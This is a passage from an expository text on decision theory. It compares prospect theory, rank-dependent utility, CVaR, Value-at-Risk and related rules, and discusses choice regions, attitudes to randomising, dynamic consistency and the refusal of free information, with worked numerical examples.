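The agent chooses D. She would turn down a sure 60 to keep it, although its mean is 51, because she gives a weight of 0.132 to a payoff with a probability of 0.05. With the same value function but unweighted probabilities, C would be worth 30.0 and D 29.4, so she would choose C. B comes last because its 5% chance of a loss has a weight of 0.111 and loss aversion more than doubles the effect. B's weights do not add up to 1, which can happen whenever a gamble has both gains and losses.

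Anunrojwong and colleagues classify this agent as risk-conscious and write her value as a weighted sum of utilities, where the weights depend nonlinearly on her belief. The weights also depend on the action, because the order of the states depends on the action.

The formulas are less reliable for very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe their weighting function as a good approximation between 5% and 95%, and the probability of D's prize is at the edge of that range. Well below 5%, the results are hard to believe. A one-in-a-million chance of a million would be worth about 69 for certain, although its mean is 1. The coin game that troubled Nicholas Bernoulli again has an infinite value, because each further toss multiplies the value of the prize by 2^0.88, or about 1.84, but divides its weight by only about 1.53.

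The median parameters do not fit all of the students' answers either. The median student would accept a coin toss that risked a $100 loss only if the possible gain was at least $202, whereas the parameters imply a minimum of about $274.

### Lottery tickets and insurance

Tversky and Kahneman's main prediction is a fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk, and 22 of the 25 students showed the full pattern. The table gives the median sure sum that the students ranked equal to each gamble, with the gamble's mean in brackets.

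| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Of winning $100 | $14 ($5) | $78 ($95) |
| Of losing $100 | −$8 (−$5) | −$84 (−$95) |

They valued the unlikely gain at more than its mean, as buyers of lottery tickets do. They would also have paid more than the mean loss to avoid the unlikely loss, as buyers of insurance do. Both attitudes reversed when the outcomes were likely. They preferred a sure $80 to a 95% chance of $100, but preferred a 95% chance of losing $100 to a certain loss of $90.

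For likely outcomes, probability weighting and diminishing sensitivity both encourage risk aversion over gains and risk seeking over losses. The weight of a 95% chance is well below 0.95, and diminishing sensitivity makes $100 less than twice as good, or as bad, as $50. For unlikely outcomes, the two conflict. Overweighting a small chance makes lottery tickets and insurance more attractive, while diminishing sensitivity makes them less attractive. If v is a power function with exponent 0.88, an agent values a chance p of a single gain above its mean only if w⁺(p) is greater than p^0.88. With the median parameters, this holds for probabilities up to about 24%, and the agent switches from risk aversion to risk seeking over losses at almost the same probability.

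Kahneman and Tversky did not think this fully explained insurance. They noted in 1979 that people also insure against moderately likely losses and sometimes ignore small chances of disaster.

### What remains of independence

Two actions are comonotonic if there is no pair of states in which one action pays more in the first state than in the second and the other pays less. Any two of the four actions A to D are comonotonic, since none of them pays less in a higher-numbered state. An insurance policy that pays 160 in state 1 and nothing otherwise is not comonotonic with B. It pays when B does badly, so it can hedge B.

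Schmeidler built a theory on this distinction in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989). He required independence only when all the actions involved are comonotonic, so that no two of them can hedge each other. A constant action is comonotonic with every action, so this axiom implies Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence. *Comonotonic Independence* (Wakker, Erev and Weber, 1994) identifies the difference between the ordinary and comonotonic axioms as exactly what separates expected utility from rank-dependent models.

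Schmeidler's axioms yield a utility function and a capacity W without assuming that the agent has probabilities. The agent uses Quiggin's formula with the capacity of each event in place of w(P(event)). The resulting sum is a Choquet integral. In Ellsberg's problem, suppose W is 1/3 for red, 1/6 for black, 1/2 for red or yellow and 2/3 for black or yellow. The agent then makes both of the common choices, which a weighting function applied to a single probability distribution cannot produce. Tversky and Kahneman also stated their 1992 theory in terms of capacities, so it covers ambiguity.

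Wakker and Tversky (1993), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, use an axiom about trade-offs. Suppose someone will receive one sum if a biased coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and has these preferences:

- (11, 20) over (10, 21)
- (30, 21) over (31, 20)

The first preference suggests that going from 10 to 11 on heads matters more to her than going from 20 to 21 on tails. The second suggests that going from 30 to 31 on heads matters less to her than going from 20 to 21 on tails. Under expected utility, the step from 10 to 11 must therefore add more utility than the step from 30 to 31. Tradeoff consistency requires that no other pair of her choices imply the opposite. Together with a few routine conditions, it implies that her preferences follow expected utility.

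But the inference fails if weights depend on rank. Tails is the better result in the first comparison and the worse one in the second, so a pessimist gives it more weight in the second and may choose as above even if both steps add the same utility. Rank-dependent utility therefore requires tradeoff consistency only among comonotonic gambles. Cumulative prospect theory restricts the condition further, to cases where the payoffs being compared are all gains or all losses, because gains and losses have different weighting functions. Tversky and Kahneman had also assumed that two gambles are equally good if their gains are equally good and their losses are too, but Wakker and Tversky showed that this axiom was unnecessary.

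Mononen (2025), in *An Axiomatization of Prospect Theory*, gave the first full set of axioms for the version of the 1979 theory that weights each probability separately. The agent must be consistent about trade-offs whatever the ranks of the payoffs, which is a stronger requirement than in rank-dependent utility. However, she needs to respect dominance and continuity only when comparing gambles with the same list of probabilities. This weaker condition allows the ticket example, where two 10% chances become one 20% chance. The 1979 theory may be more accurate for describing people who do not notice that two gambles are nearly identical, but it is a poor basis for advice.

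### Can rank-dependent weights be rational?

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that prospect theory's departures from expected utility must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and in 1992 they called it "a descriptive, not a normative, theory". The cumulative version removed the violations of dominance, but choices can still depend on whether the same money is described as a gain or a loss, which few would defend as rational.

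Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a form of rank-dependent utility, risk-weighted expected utility, as a rule for rational choice. It applies Quiggin's formula to the agent's own degrees of belief, with no reference point. Buchak holds that an agent choosing a means to her ends must settle how much she values each outcome, how likely each action is to produce it, and how far a chance of doing better makes up for a risk of doing worse. Expected utility fixes the answer to the last question by setting w(p) = p for everyone. Buchak leaves the answer to the agent, who may care about features of the whole gamble, such as its guaranteed minimum.

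Buchak's rule distinguishes between the two coffee drinkers who refuse a coin toss between no cups and two cups. The one who cannot stand a second cup has a concave u, while the one who hates to risk having none has a linear u and w(½) below ½.

A simple example is w(p) = p². The agent then values a gamble at the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it. With u(x) = x, the four actions are worth 30, 44.4, 45.8 and 26.6, so she picks C. She also makes both of the common choices in Allais's problem if 5 million has twice the utility of 1 million and winning nothing has a utility of zero.

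The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015) that expected utility can accommodate all these preferences if the outcomes include the risk. Getting 60 from a gamble that might have lost 100 is then a different outcome from getting 60 for certain. Buchak answers that riskiness is a property of the gamble, not of any of its outcomes. Someone who has won 60 may feel no worse for having taken a risk, in which case the new description misstates what she cares about. Like the appeal to regret in Allais's problem, such detailed descriptions can also fit almost any pattern of choice.

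Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a harder problem in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). If outcomes include everything the agent cares about, each choice is part of the much larger gamble of her life. Suppose w(p) = p², u(x) = x and she is offered a coin toss that will win her 150 or lose her 100. On its own, the toss is worth −37.5, so she refuses it. Now suppose her other income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10,000, independently of the coin. Adding the toss raises her total value by about 23.5, so she accepts it. The increase is close to the toss's mean of 25 because the toss hardly changes which outcomes are among her worst. Thoma and Weisberg found that, on one natural way of including the rest of the agent's life, Buchak's model no longer gives the usual choices in Allais's problem.

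A defender of the theory could let her judge the toss by itself, but its payoffs would then be only means to the things she cares about, whereas Buchak's argument concerns how an agent pursues her ends. The objection therefore weakens the theory as an account of caution about modest sums. It is a much weaker objection where a single gamble largely determines a person's prospects, as with a dangerous operation or the choice of a career. Other critics argue that the theory fails when choices come in sequence.

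### Choosing the reference point

Every calculation in prospect theory depends on the reference point that separates gains from losses. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that they had no formal theory of how people frame a choice, and Wakker and Tversky's axioms take the reference point as given. The usual assumption is that the reference point is the status quo, but Kahneman and Tversky describe several exceptions. An unexpected tax deduction from a paycheck feels like a loss rather than a smaller gain. An entrepreneur who does better than her competitors in a slump may see a small loss as a gain.

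Kahneman and Tversky's example of a businessman who has just lost 2,000 shows how much a choice can depend on the reference point. He can take a sure 1,000 or a coin toss for 2,000 or nothing. If he has accepted the loss, both options are gains, and with the median parameters the coin toss is worth only 77% as much to him as the sure 1,000, so he takes the sure sum. If he still measures from where he started, he is choosing between a sure loss of 1,000 and a coin toss between losing 2,000 and losing nothing. The coin toss is then 84% as bad as the sure loss, so he gambles.

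Suppose the agent in the four-action problem had been counting on 60. Relative to 60, A is a sure loss of 30, while B loses 160 with probability 0.05 and otherwise breaks even.

| Reference point | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 14.7 | 27.2 | 39.0 |
| 60 | −44.9 | −21.8 | −22.7 | −16.5 |

Raising the reference point to 60 leaves D ranked first, but if D is not available, it changes her choice from C to B, the action with the disaster. An analyst who can pick the reference point after seeing the choice can therefore explain either choice. The theory makes a firm prediction only if something other than the choice fixes the reference point. The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what the person recently expected to receive, which researchers can at least ask about or vary in an experiment.

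People can also change the reference point deliberately. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that someone who wants to avoid gambling to escape a loss should write the outcomes of her options as total wealth. No outcome then counts as a loss, and on their account she would no longer seek risks, except for long shots at a large gain.

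## How the rules change which action is chosen

The table shows the results of applying all six rules to the four-action problem. Both tail rules use α = 10%, the penalty β on standard deviation is 1, and the prospect theory figures are certainty equivalents with a reference point of zero.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30 | 52 | 47.75 | 51 | B |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 30 | −100 | 20 | 0 | A |
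| Mean − standard deviation | 30 | 17.1 | 41.1 | −35.1 | C |
| Value-at-Risk | 30 | 60 | 45 | 0 | B |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | 30 | −20 | 32.5 | 0 | C |
| Prospect theory | 30 | 21.2 | 42.6 | 64.3 | D |

The mean ranks B first because a payoff of 60 in 95% of cases outweighs the disaster. Value-at-Risk also ranks B first, but only because the disaster's 5% probability is below the tail level. Maximin ranks A first because it has the highest minimum payoff. Mean minus standard deviation and CVaR both rank C first. Mean minus standard deviation ranks D last because D's payoff of 420 is so far from its mean, while CVaR ranks B last because the disaster makes up half of B's worst tenth of outcomes. Prospect theory ranks D first because it gives the 5% chance of 420 a weight of 13%.

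The rules also respond differently to changes in p, the believed probability of B's disaster. B pays −100 with probability p and 60 otherwise, while A pays 30 for certain.

| Rule | Highest p at which B is at least as good as A |
|---|---|
| Mean | 18.75% |
| Value-at-Risk | 10% |
| Prospect theory | 3.1% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 2.7% |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | 1.9% |
| Maximin | 0 |

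For problems with two states and two actions, Chen proved that CVaR moves this threshold against the action whose CVaR is further below its mean at the belief where a risk-neutral agent is indifferent. Here that belief is p = 18.75%, where B's CVaR is 130 below its mean and A's equals its mean, so a CVaR agent switches from B to A sooner than a risk-neutral agent.

Here every rule selects B up to some probability and A above it. In other problems, an agent may choose an action at two beliefs and reject it at beliefs between them.

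### Choice regions under expected utility

An action's choice region is the set of beliefs at which the agent chooses that action. Anunrojwong and colleagues point out that anyone who wants only to influence the agent's actions could describe her by these regions, without a utility function.

Under expected utility, every choice region is convex: if an action is best at two beliefs, it is best at any mixture of them. To prove this, suppose a is best at μ and at ν, and let b be any other action. Then

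ρ(μ, a) ≥ ρ(μ, b) and ρ(ν, a) ≥ ρ(ν, b).

Multiply the first inequality by λ and the second by 1 − λ, then add them. Since value is linear in beliefs, the result is

ρ(λμ + (1 − λ)ν, a) ≥ ρ(λμ + (1 − λ)ν, b),

so a is also best at the mixture. Savage's businessman reasons in the same way when he buys the property before the election because he would buy it whoever won.

Wald's maximin rule also has convex regions, even though it is not linear. A state is possible under a mixture of two beliefs if it is possible under either one, so an action's worst payoff under the mixture is the lower of its worst payoffs under the two beliefs. If a's worst payoff is at least as high as b's under each belief, it is also at least as high under the mixture.

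### A queue with a gap in the middle

Take the customer who cannot see the queue, and suppose she joins if her mean wait plus twice its standard deviation is at most 35 minutes. The wait will be either 10 or 30 minutes. If p is the probability of the long wait, she compares 35 with

10 + 20p + 40√(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of 30 minutes | Mean | Twice the standard deviation | Total | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
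| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | yes |
| 0.3 | 16 | 18.3 | 34.3 | yes |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 40 | no |
| 0.9 | 28 | 12 | 40 | no |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | yes |

She joins if she is sure of either wait, but leaves if p is between about 0.32 and 0.98. She therefore joins over two separate ranges of p.

This customer accepts a sure 30-minute wait but walks away when she has a 10% chance of waiting only 10 minutes and otherwise waits 30. No rule that satisfies dominance can produce this pattern. The uncertain wait is never longer than the sure one, so under such a rule a customer who would join for a sure 30 minutes must also join at every value of p. The same flaw made an agent reject action C after its payoff in state 4 had risen.

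Mean minus standard deviation can also leave gaps without violating dominance, though it leaves none in a numerical example from Anunrojwong and colleagues. Serving each customer takes a random time averaging one unit. With n people ahead of her, a customer's wait has a mean of n + 1 and a standard deviation of √(n + 1). She joins if the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations is at most 7.5. She therefore joins when she knows that zero, one or two people are ahead, and also when she is unsure which of those three lengths is correct, whatever probabilities she gives them. There is no gap because her wait is already uncertain when she knows the length.

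But there are two other beliefs under which she is just willing to join. The first gives a 76% chance that nobody is ahead and a 24% chance that four people are. The second gives a 93% chance that two people are ahead and a 7% chance that three are. At an equal mixture of the two, her total is 7.7 and she leaves. Neither belief dominates the other, because the first gives her a better chance of a very short wait and the second a better chance of avoiding a very long one.

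### The shape of each rule

Suppose the alternative to an action a has a fixed value c, as leaving the queue does. The agent then chooses a at every belief μ where ρ(μ, a) is at least c. If ρ is concave in beliefs, the set of these beliefs is convex. If ρ is convex, the set of beliefs where the agent chooses the alternative is convex, but the set where it chooses a may have a gap.

| Rule | Value as a function of beliefs | Action's region | Alternative's region |
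|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | linear | convex | convex |
| Minimum over utility parameters | concave | convex | may have a gap |
| Mean − standard deviation | convex | may have a gap | convex |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | convex | may have a gap | convex |
| Value-at-Risk | changes in jumps | convex | convex |
| Prospect theory | neither concave nor convex | may have a gap | may have a gap |

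The **minimum over utility parameters** is concave, as the concert ticket example showed. The buyer chose the ticket only at intermediate probabilities of Mozart, so the range of probabilities at which the buyer chose the book has a gap in the middle.

The mean minus β times the standard deviation is convex in beliefs, because the mean is linear and the standard deviation is concave. To see that the standard deviation is concave, write the variance as E[x²] − (E[x])². Both means are linear in beliefs and the subtracted square is convex, so the variance is concave. Its square root is also concave, because the square root function is increasing and concave.

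Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR) is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of the belief. Chen uses these functions to divide an action's choice region into finitely many pieces, one for each function that can be the highest. Each piece is convex, but the whole region may not be.

**Value-at-Risk.** An action's α-quantile is at least c exactly when the probability of getting less than c is at most α. That probability is the sum of μ(ω) over the states where the action yields less than c, so the condition is a linear inequality in μ. The action's region is therefore a half-space, which contains all the beliefs on one side of a flat boundary.

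**Prospect theory.** For gains, the theory applies the weighting function w to the probability of reaching each payoff level. These probabilities are linear in beliefs, so the value would be convex in beliefs if w were convex and concave if w were concave. Tversky and Kahneman's inverse-S curve is concave at low probabilities and convex at high ones. A 10% chance has a weight of 0.186, above the 0.130 halfway between the weights of 0% and 20%. A 90% chance has a weight of 0.712, below the 0.804 halfway between the weights of 80% and 100%.

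These results assume that the alternative has a fixed value. When both actions are risky, Value-at-Risk can also leave a gap in the range of beliefs at which the agent prefers one of them. Suppose one action pays 30, 10 and 10 in three states, another pays 20, 0 and 20, and α = 10%. If the agent is sure of state 1, she prefers the first action, by 30 to 20. If she gives states 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, she again prefers the first, by 10 to 0. But at an equal mixture of these two beliefs, state 2 has a probability of only 7.5%, which is below α, so she prefers the second action, by 20 to 10.

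CVaR respects dominance, so it cannot reproduce the queue example with sure waits of 10 and 30 minutes. Chen proved more generally that with two states and two actions, the beliefs at which CVaR chooses an action always form an interval. Plotted against the probability of one state, an action's CVaR is flat on one side of a kink and a sloping line on the other. If both actions do better in the same state, their kinks coincide, so the difference between their CVaRs is also flat on one side and a line on the other. If they do better in different states, the difference moves in only one direction. In both cases, an action chosen at two beliefs is also chosen at every belief between them.

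With three states, there can be a gap between the beliefs under which a CVaR agent chooses an action. With α = 50%, the action that was worth 60 under each of two beliefs and 48 under an equal mixture loses to a sure 55 whenever the riskier belief has a weight between about 0.21 and 0.875. This does not violate dominance, because neither a sure 60 nor an 80% chance of 100 dominates the other. The CVaR agent's gap is therefore easier to defend than that of the customer who refuses a chance of a shorter wait.

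### Hedging and randomising

A mixed belief affects an action's lottery in the same way as a coin toss between two lotteries, so the shape of ρ also describes the agent's attitude to randomising. This is distinct from her attitude to hedging. The table compares hedging, by holding half of B and half of D, with randomising, by tossing a fair coin to choose between them.

| Rule | B | D | Half of each | Coin toss |
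|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52 | 51 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Maximin | −100 | 0 | −50 | −100 |
| Mean − standard deviation | 17.1 | −35.1 | 2.9 | −14.2 |
| Value-at-Risk | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | −20 | 0 | −10 | −25 |
| Prospect theory (value, not money) | 14.7 | 39.0 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

All four cautious rules rank the divided holding above the toss. Under CVaR, the toss is worth less than either action. Prospect theory slightly favours the toss, because halving the probability of the 420 outcome reduces its weight only from 0.132 to 0.091.

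People who dislike randomising can be worse off in total when positions are assigned by a fair lottery. Suppose two people must take one position each. One position pays nothing, and the other loses 0, 10 or 20 with equal probability. With α = 50%, their CVaRs are 0 and −16.7. If a coin decides who gets which, each person faces a lottery with a CVaR of −10, so the total falls from −16.7 to −20, even though their combined payoff is the same in every state. Blier-Wong and colleagues call this difference of 3.3 the fairness premium. A payment of 5 from whoever gets the safe position to the other person removes it. They note that random assignment is a standard way to allocate school places and to break ties in auctions.

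An agent can value a toss between two options at less than their average without disliking randomising. The agent with exponential utility, for example, has certainty equivalents of 30 for A, 47.2 for C and 37.9 for a toss between them, which is below the average of 38.6. But she maximises expected utility, so she never ranks a toss below both of its options. A better test of whether an agent dislikes randomising is whether she would pay to avoid a toss between two options she ranks equal.

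By this test, the CVaR and mean-standard deviation agents can dislike randomising. A Value-at-Risk agent is neutral, because a mixture of two lotteries with the same quantile also has that quantile. Blier-Wong and colleagues call this property betweenness, which requires any mixture of two equally ranked lotteries to have the same rank as they do. Betweenness is weaker than independence.

An agent who follows prospect theory may value a coin toss between two equally ranked options less or more than either option. For example, she ranks a 90% chance of 100 equal to a sure 67.9, but values a coin toss between them at only 64.4. She ranks a 10% chance of 100 equal to a sure 14.8, but values a coin toss between those two at 15.2.

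A cautious agent may even prefer to choose by coin toss. If the concert-ticket buyer had to choose between a Mozart concert and a Bartók concert, she would value either ticket at 0 but a coin toss between them at 5.

### Before or after the draw

The Gilboa–Schmeidler rule favoured a coin toss in Ellsberg's problem, where the toss came after the draw. A different order can change that. Let an urn contain red and black balls, and let the agent consider every probability of red from 0.3 to 0.7. If winning has a utility of 1, a bet on either colour is worth 0.3. If she tosses a coin after the draw to decide which colour she has bet on, the toss is worth

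min over P of [½P(red) + ½P(black)] = ½.

Now suppose she tosses the coin before the draw and values each resulting bet separately, using the worst probability for that bet. The toss is then worth

½ min P(red) + ½ min P(black) = 0.3.

In the first calculation, she uses one distribution for the whole toss, so a low probability of red implies a high probability of black. In the second, she treats red as scarce if the coin picks red and black as scarce if it picks black. If she held a single belief, there would be no minimum to take, and the two calculations would agree.

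Dean and Ortoleva keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, in which each state yields a lottery, so the coin is flipped after the state is determined. They mention an alternative framework that makes no assumption about the order. The choice of framework matters because the axiom of uncertainty aversion represents a preference for hedging only when the mixing takes place within each state.

Whether the order should matter depends on how the urn's contents are determined. If someone could fill the urn after seeing the coin land, he could put in fewer balls of the colour selected by the toss, and the agent would be right to value the toss at 0.3. If the urn's contents are already fixed and the coin is independent of them, her chance of winning is one half in either order. An agent who still values an early toss at 0.3 must be judging each bet after the coin lands rather than the whole arrangement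 in advance.

The rules with a single belief do not depend on the order in this way if the agent values the whole toss before it happens, because an independent coin produces the same lottery whether it is tossed before or after the state is settled. But if the coin is tossed first and she waits for the result before valuing the action she gets, her valuation may change. For example, the CVaR agent values a toss between B and D at −25 beforehand, but afterwards she has either B, which she values at −20, or D, which she values at 0.

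A pessimist who distrusts her probabilities for the urn therefore sees a coin as protection, because its probability is known, but one who trusts her probabilities and gives extra weight to bad outcomes may see the coin only as another source of risk.

Dean and Ortoleva combine both kinds of pessimism in one model. Their agent judges an action by the worst of a set of beliefs, and a lottery with known probabilities by the worst of a set of convex weighting functions. Suppose her only weighting function is w(p) = p². A fair coin toss for a prize of utility 1 is then worth 0.25, while a bet on the urn is still worth 0.3. She would rather bet on the urn, the opposite of what Ellsberg's subjects usually choose. So an agent who likes hedges may still prefer unknown probabilities to known ones if she distorts the known ones strongly enough.

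### Uncertainty as a cost

A concave utility function already produces aversion to variation in money. The dispute is over aversion to variation in utility, which Dean and Ortoleva isolate by mixing outcomes in utility. In their construction, mixing a coin toss between $10 and $0 in equal parts with the same bet on the opposite side of the coin gives a sure sum whose utility is halfway between those of $0 and $10. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between that sum and the toss, because both have the same mean utility. Dean and Ortoleva's pessimist may strictly prefer the sum, because its utility does not vary.

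Defenders of expected utility can accept that uncertainty is often costly. Anunrojwong and colleagues suggest that a customer may dislike an uncertain wait because she wants to plan the rest of her day. Suppose that before joining the queue, she must tell a friend when she will be free. If she names t minutes and waits x, let the cost be

x + 0.2(x − t)²,

so that being 10 minutes off is as bad as waiting another 20 minutes. The best t is the mean wait, and her expected cost is the mean plus 0.2 times the variance. With waits of 10 or 30 minutes and a limit of 35, she joins if she is sure of either wait, but leaves if the probability of the long one is between about 0.35 and 0.90.

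This customer's region for joining has a gap even though she maximises expected utility. The proof of convexity applies to single actions, and "join" covers many, such as joining and naming 10 minutes or joining and naming 30. Each of these actions has a convex region, but their union is not convex. So if an agent also has a plan to make that the observer cannot see, a gap in the region he observes is not evidence against expected utility.

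But if finishing early does her no harm because she can wait for her friend, she can always name 30 minutes and never be late. Her expected loss is then just her mean wait, and the gap disappears. The need to plan can justify refusing a chance of a shorter wait only if being early does some harm.

CVaR has a similar interpretation. The sum b in its formula is committed before the payoff is known, and a bank that must set aside capital today has a reason to care about the whole lottery it faces today. That concern is harder to justify when there is nothing to prepare. The CVaR agent would pay up to 5 to swap the toss between B and D for B, although B is the worse of the two results the toss could give her. Before the toss, her worst tenth includes B's disaster and D's payoffs of zero, and the swap replaces most of those zeros with 60s.

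As with Allais's guaranteed million, her defenders and critics disagree about whether she may count the riskiness of a whole lottery against it, even when the risk has no further effect on her life.

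## Plans, later choices and the value of information

A CVaR agent can value a coin toss between two lotteries less than either lottery alone. If she still has a choice to make after the toss, this can lead her to plan one action and later take another. Decision theorists study such cases with decision trees, where each branching point is either a choice or a chance event. A plan specifies an action for every choice she might reach. She is dynamically consistent if she later carries out the plan she judged best at the start.

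### A plan she will not carry out

The agent with α = 50% valued the gamble at 60 under each of two beliefs but at 48 under an equal mixture of them. Suppose she can take a sure 55 instead, and one of two equally likely signals will arrive before she chooses. After the risky signal, the gamble pays 0 with probability 0.2 and 100 otherwise. After the safe signal, it pays 60 for certain. She can choose the gamble or the sure 55 after each signal, so she has four possible plans.

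| Plan | Payoffs | CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble after either signal | 0 (10%), 60 (50%), 100 (40%) | 48 |
| Gamble only after the risky signal | 0 (10%), 55 (50%), 100 (40%) | 44 |
| Gamble only after the safe signal | 55 (50%), 60 (50%) | 55 |
| Never gamble | 55 (100%) | 55 |

Both of the best plans refuse the gamble after the risky signal. But once that signal arrives, the gamble is worth 60 to her, so she takes it, as she does after the safe signal. If she foresees this, waiting for the signal is worth 48 to her, the value of the lottery in the first row, while choosing now is worth 55. She would therefore pay up to 7 to avoid a free signal.

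Free information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser. Let P(s) be the probability of signal s, and EU(a | s) the expected utility of action a after it. Then

Σ P(s) maxₐ EU(a | s) ≥ maxₐ Σ P(s) EU(a | s),

because choosing the best action for each signal is at least as good as using one action for all of them. The left-hand side is her value with the signal. By linearity in beliefs, the right-hand side is her value without it. With utility equal to payoff, the gamble is worth 80 after the risky signal and 60 after the safe one. She gambles in both cases, so the signal is worth nothing to her. If the sure payment were 65, she would take it after the safe signal, and the signal would be worth 2.5.

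### From consistent plans to independence

The economist Peter Hammond gave the most formal version of the argument that departing from independence makes plans inconsistent. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, separates the premises:

- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan she judged best at the start.
- Consequentialism: at each choice, she chooses as if the rest of the tree were a new problem. Branches that can no longer occur make no difference.
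- Reduction: she values a plan only by the overall probabilities it gives to the payoffs.

(Hammond used "consequentialism" for the broader principle that only consequences matter. The narrower sense is Machina's.)

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, use two decision trees to prove that consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction together imply independence. Suppose the agent prefers L to M. In one tree she chooses between them. In the other she reaches that choice with probability p and otherwise receives N. Consequentialism implies that she takes L in both trees. Dynamic consistency then implies that taking L was also the better plan at the start of the second tree. Reduction equates the two plans with the mixtures pL + (1 − p)N and pM + (1 − p)N, so she prefers the mixture with L, as independence requires.

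Howard Raiffa applied this reasoning to Allais's problem in 1968. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If the agent draws an orange ball, she gets a fixed prize. If she draws a white one, she chooses between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. At 8.55 she announces what she would choose, at 9.00 she draws, and at 9.05 she chooses if the ball is white. If the fixed prize is a million, her announcement is a choice between Allais's F and G. If the prize is nothing, it is a choice between F′ and G′. Someone with the common preferences announces the sure million in the first case and the gamble in the second. But once she has drawn a white ball, she faces the same choice in both cases. If the orange prize no longer matters to her, she will choose the same option in both, contrary to one of her announcements.

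Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the case in terms of mistakes that an agent could have foreseen, as opposed to bad luck. He builds on an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the sum seems small next to the price of the car, but then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such mistakes in every finite decision tree, including those she will never face, if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. These conditions exclude both Allais's preferences and Gilboa and Schmeidler's sets of beliefs.

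### Which premise to give up

Anyone who violates independence must give up at least one of the three premises. Lotito compares the options in a decision tree from the philosopher Edward McClennen, based on a pattern of choice that Kahneman and Tversky found. The agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. She can take a ticket or play a game. The ticket pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. The game gives her nothing with probability 66%, and otherwise lets her choose between the sure $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. At the start, she ranks the 33% chance of $2,500 above the ticket.

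| Way of choosing | What she does | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | plays, planning to go for $2,500, then switches to $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400 |
| Sophisticated | foresees the switch and takes the ticket | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | plays and goes for $2,500 as planned | 33% chance of $2,500 |

A myopic agent gives up dynamic consistency. The result is hard to defend, because the ticket she turned down dominates the lottery she gets.

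A sophisticated agent rules out any plan she expects to abandon. She keeps dynamic consistency and consequentialism but gives up reduction. She would take the 33% chance of $2,500 if it required a single choice, but she turns it down when it requires two. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra model her as a team with one member at each choice, each anticipating what later members will do. She avoids dominated results but misses the lottery she likes best, and she is the agent who pays 7 to avoid the signal.

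Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consequentialism. Machina argues that an agent who cares about whole lotteries should treat a risk she has already run as consumed rather than irrelevant. At each later choice, she values her options together with the branches that did not occur. After the risky signal, the CVaR agent would compare whole plans. If she would have gambled after the safe signal, gambling now is worth 48 and refusing is worth 55, so she refuses as planned.

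The drawback of keeping to a plan is that two people with the same money, beliefs and options may choose differently because one of them once faced a risk that never materialised. In some cases this is reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets a good that they cannot share. If past chances did not count, a second toss would seem as fair as the first. But tossing again only if a particular person wins would give the other an overall chance of three quarters. Here the chance that each person had is a reason to keep to the plan. Such a reason is harder to find for the CVaR agent, who cares only about her own final payoff.

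McClennen's resolute agent also gives up consequentialism. She adopts a plan and keeps to it because she adopted it, even where she would choose differently if she faced the later choice afresh. Lotito treats this as substantially the same model as Machina's. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice seems compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. For example, after the risky signal, the CVaR agent values the gamble at 60 and the alternative at 55. Her earlier ranking favoured refusing the gamble, but she needs a reason to act on that ranking now.

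Gul and Lantto explored a weaker form of consequentialism. It requires that if an agent later faces only options she could have had at the start, including one that was then among the best, she still ranks that option among the best. Intervening events have neither taken that option away nor given her a new one, so she has no reason for disappointment or elation. Gul and Lantto proved that if her preferences are continuous and respect strict dominance, this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which means that when she ranks two lotteries equally, she ranks any mixture of them equally too.

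She also needs betweenness to plan for different contingencies separately. If "drive if it rains, cycle if it is sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it is sunny" are both best plans, then "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny" should be one too. CVaR, mean minus standard deviation and prospect theory violate betweenness. Value-at-Risk satisfies it, but the theorem does not apply because Value-at-Risk is not continuous and respects dominance only weakly.

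### Refusing free information

Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information. For example, the Value-at-Risk agent with α = 10% prefers B to A, but as shown earlier, a 6% chance of losing 100 whichever she chooses lowers B's value to −100 and leaves A's at 30. Now suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses, whether that loss has occurred.

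- If she accepts and the loss has not occurred, she chooses B, so accepting is worth −100 to her.
- If she declines, she chooses A, so declining is worth 30.

She would pay up to 130 not to know, and anyone who controls what she learns could exploit this.

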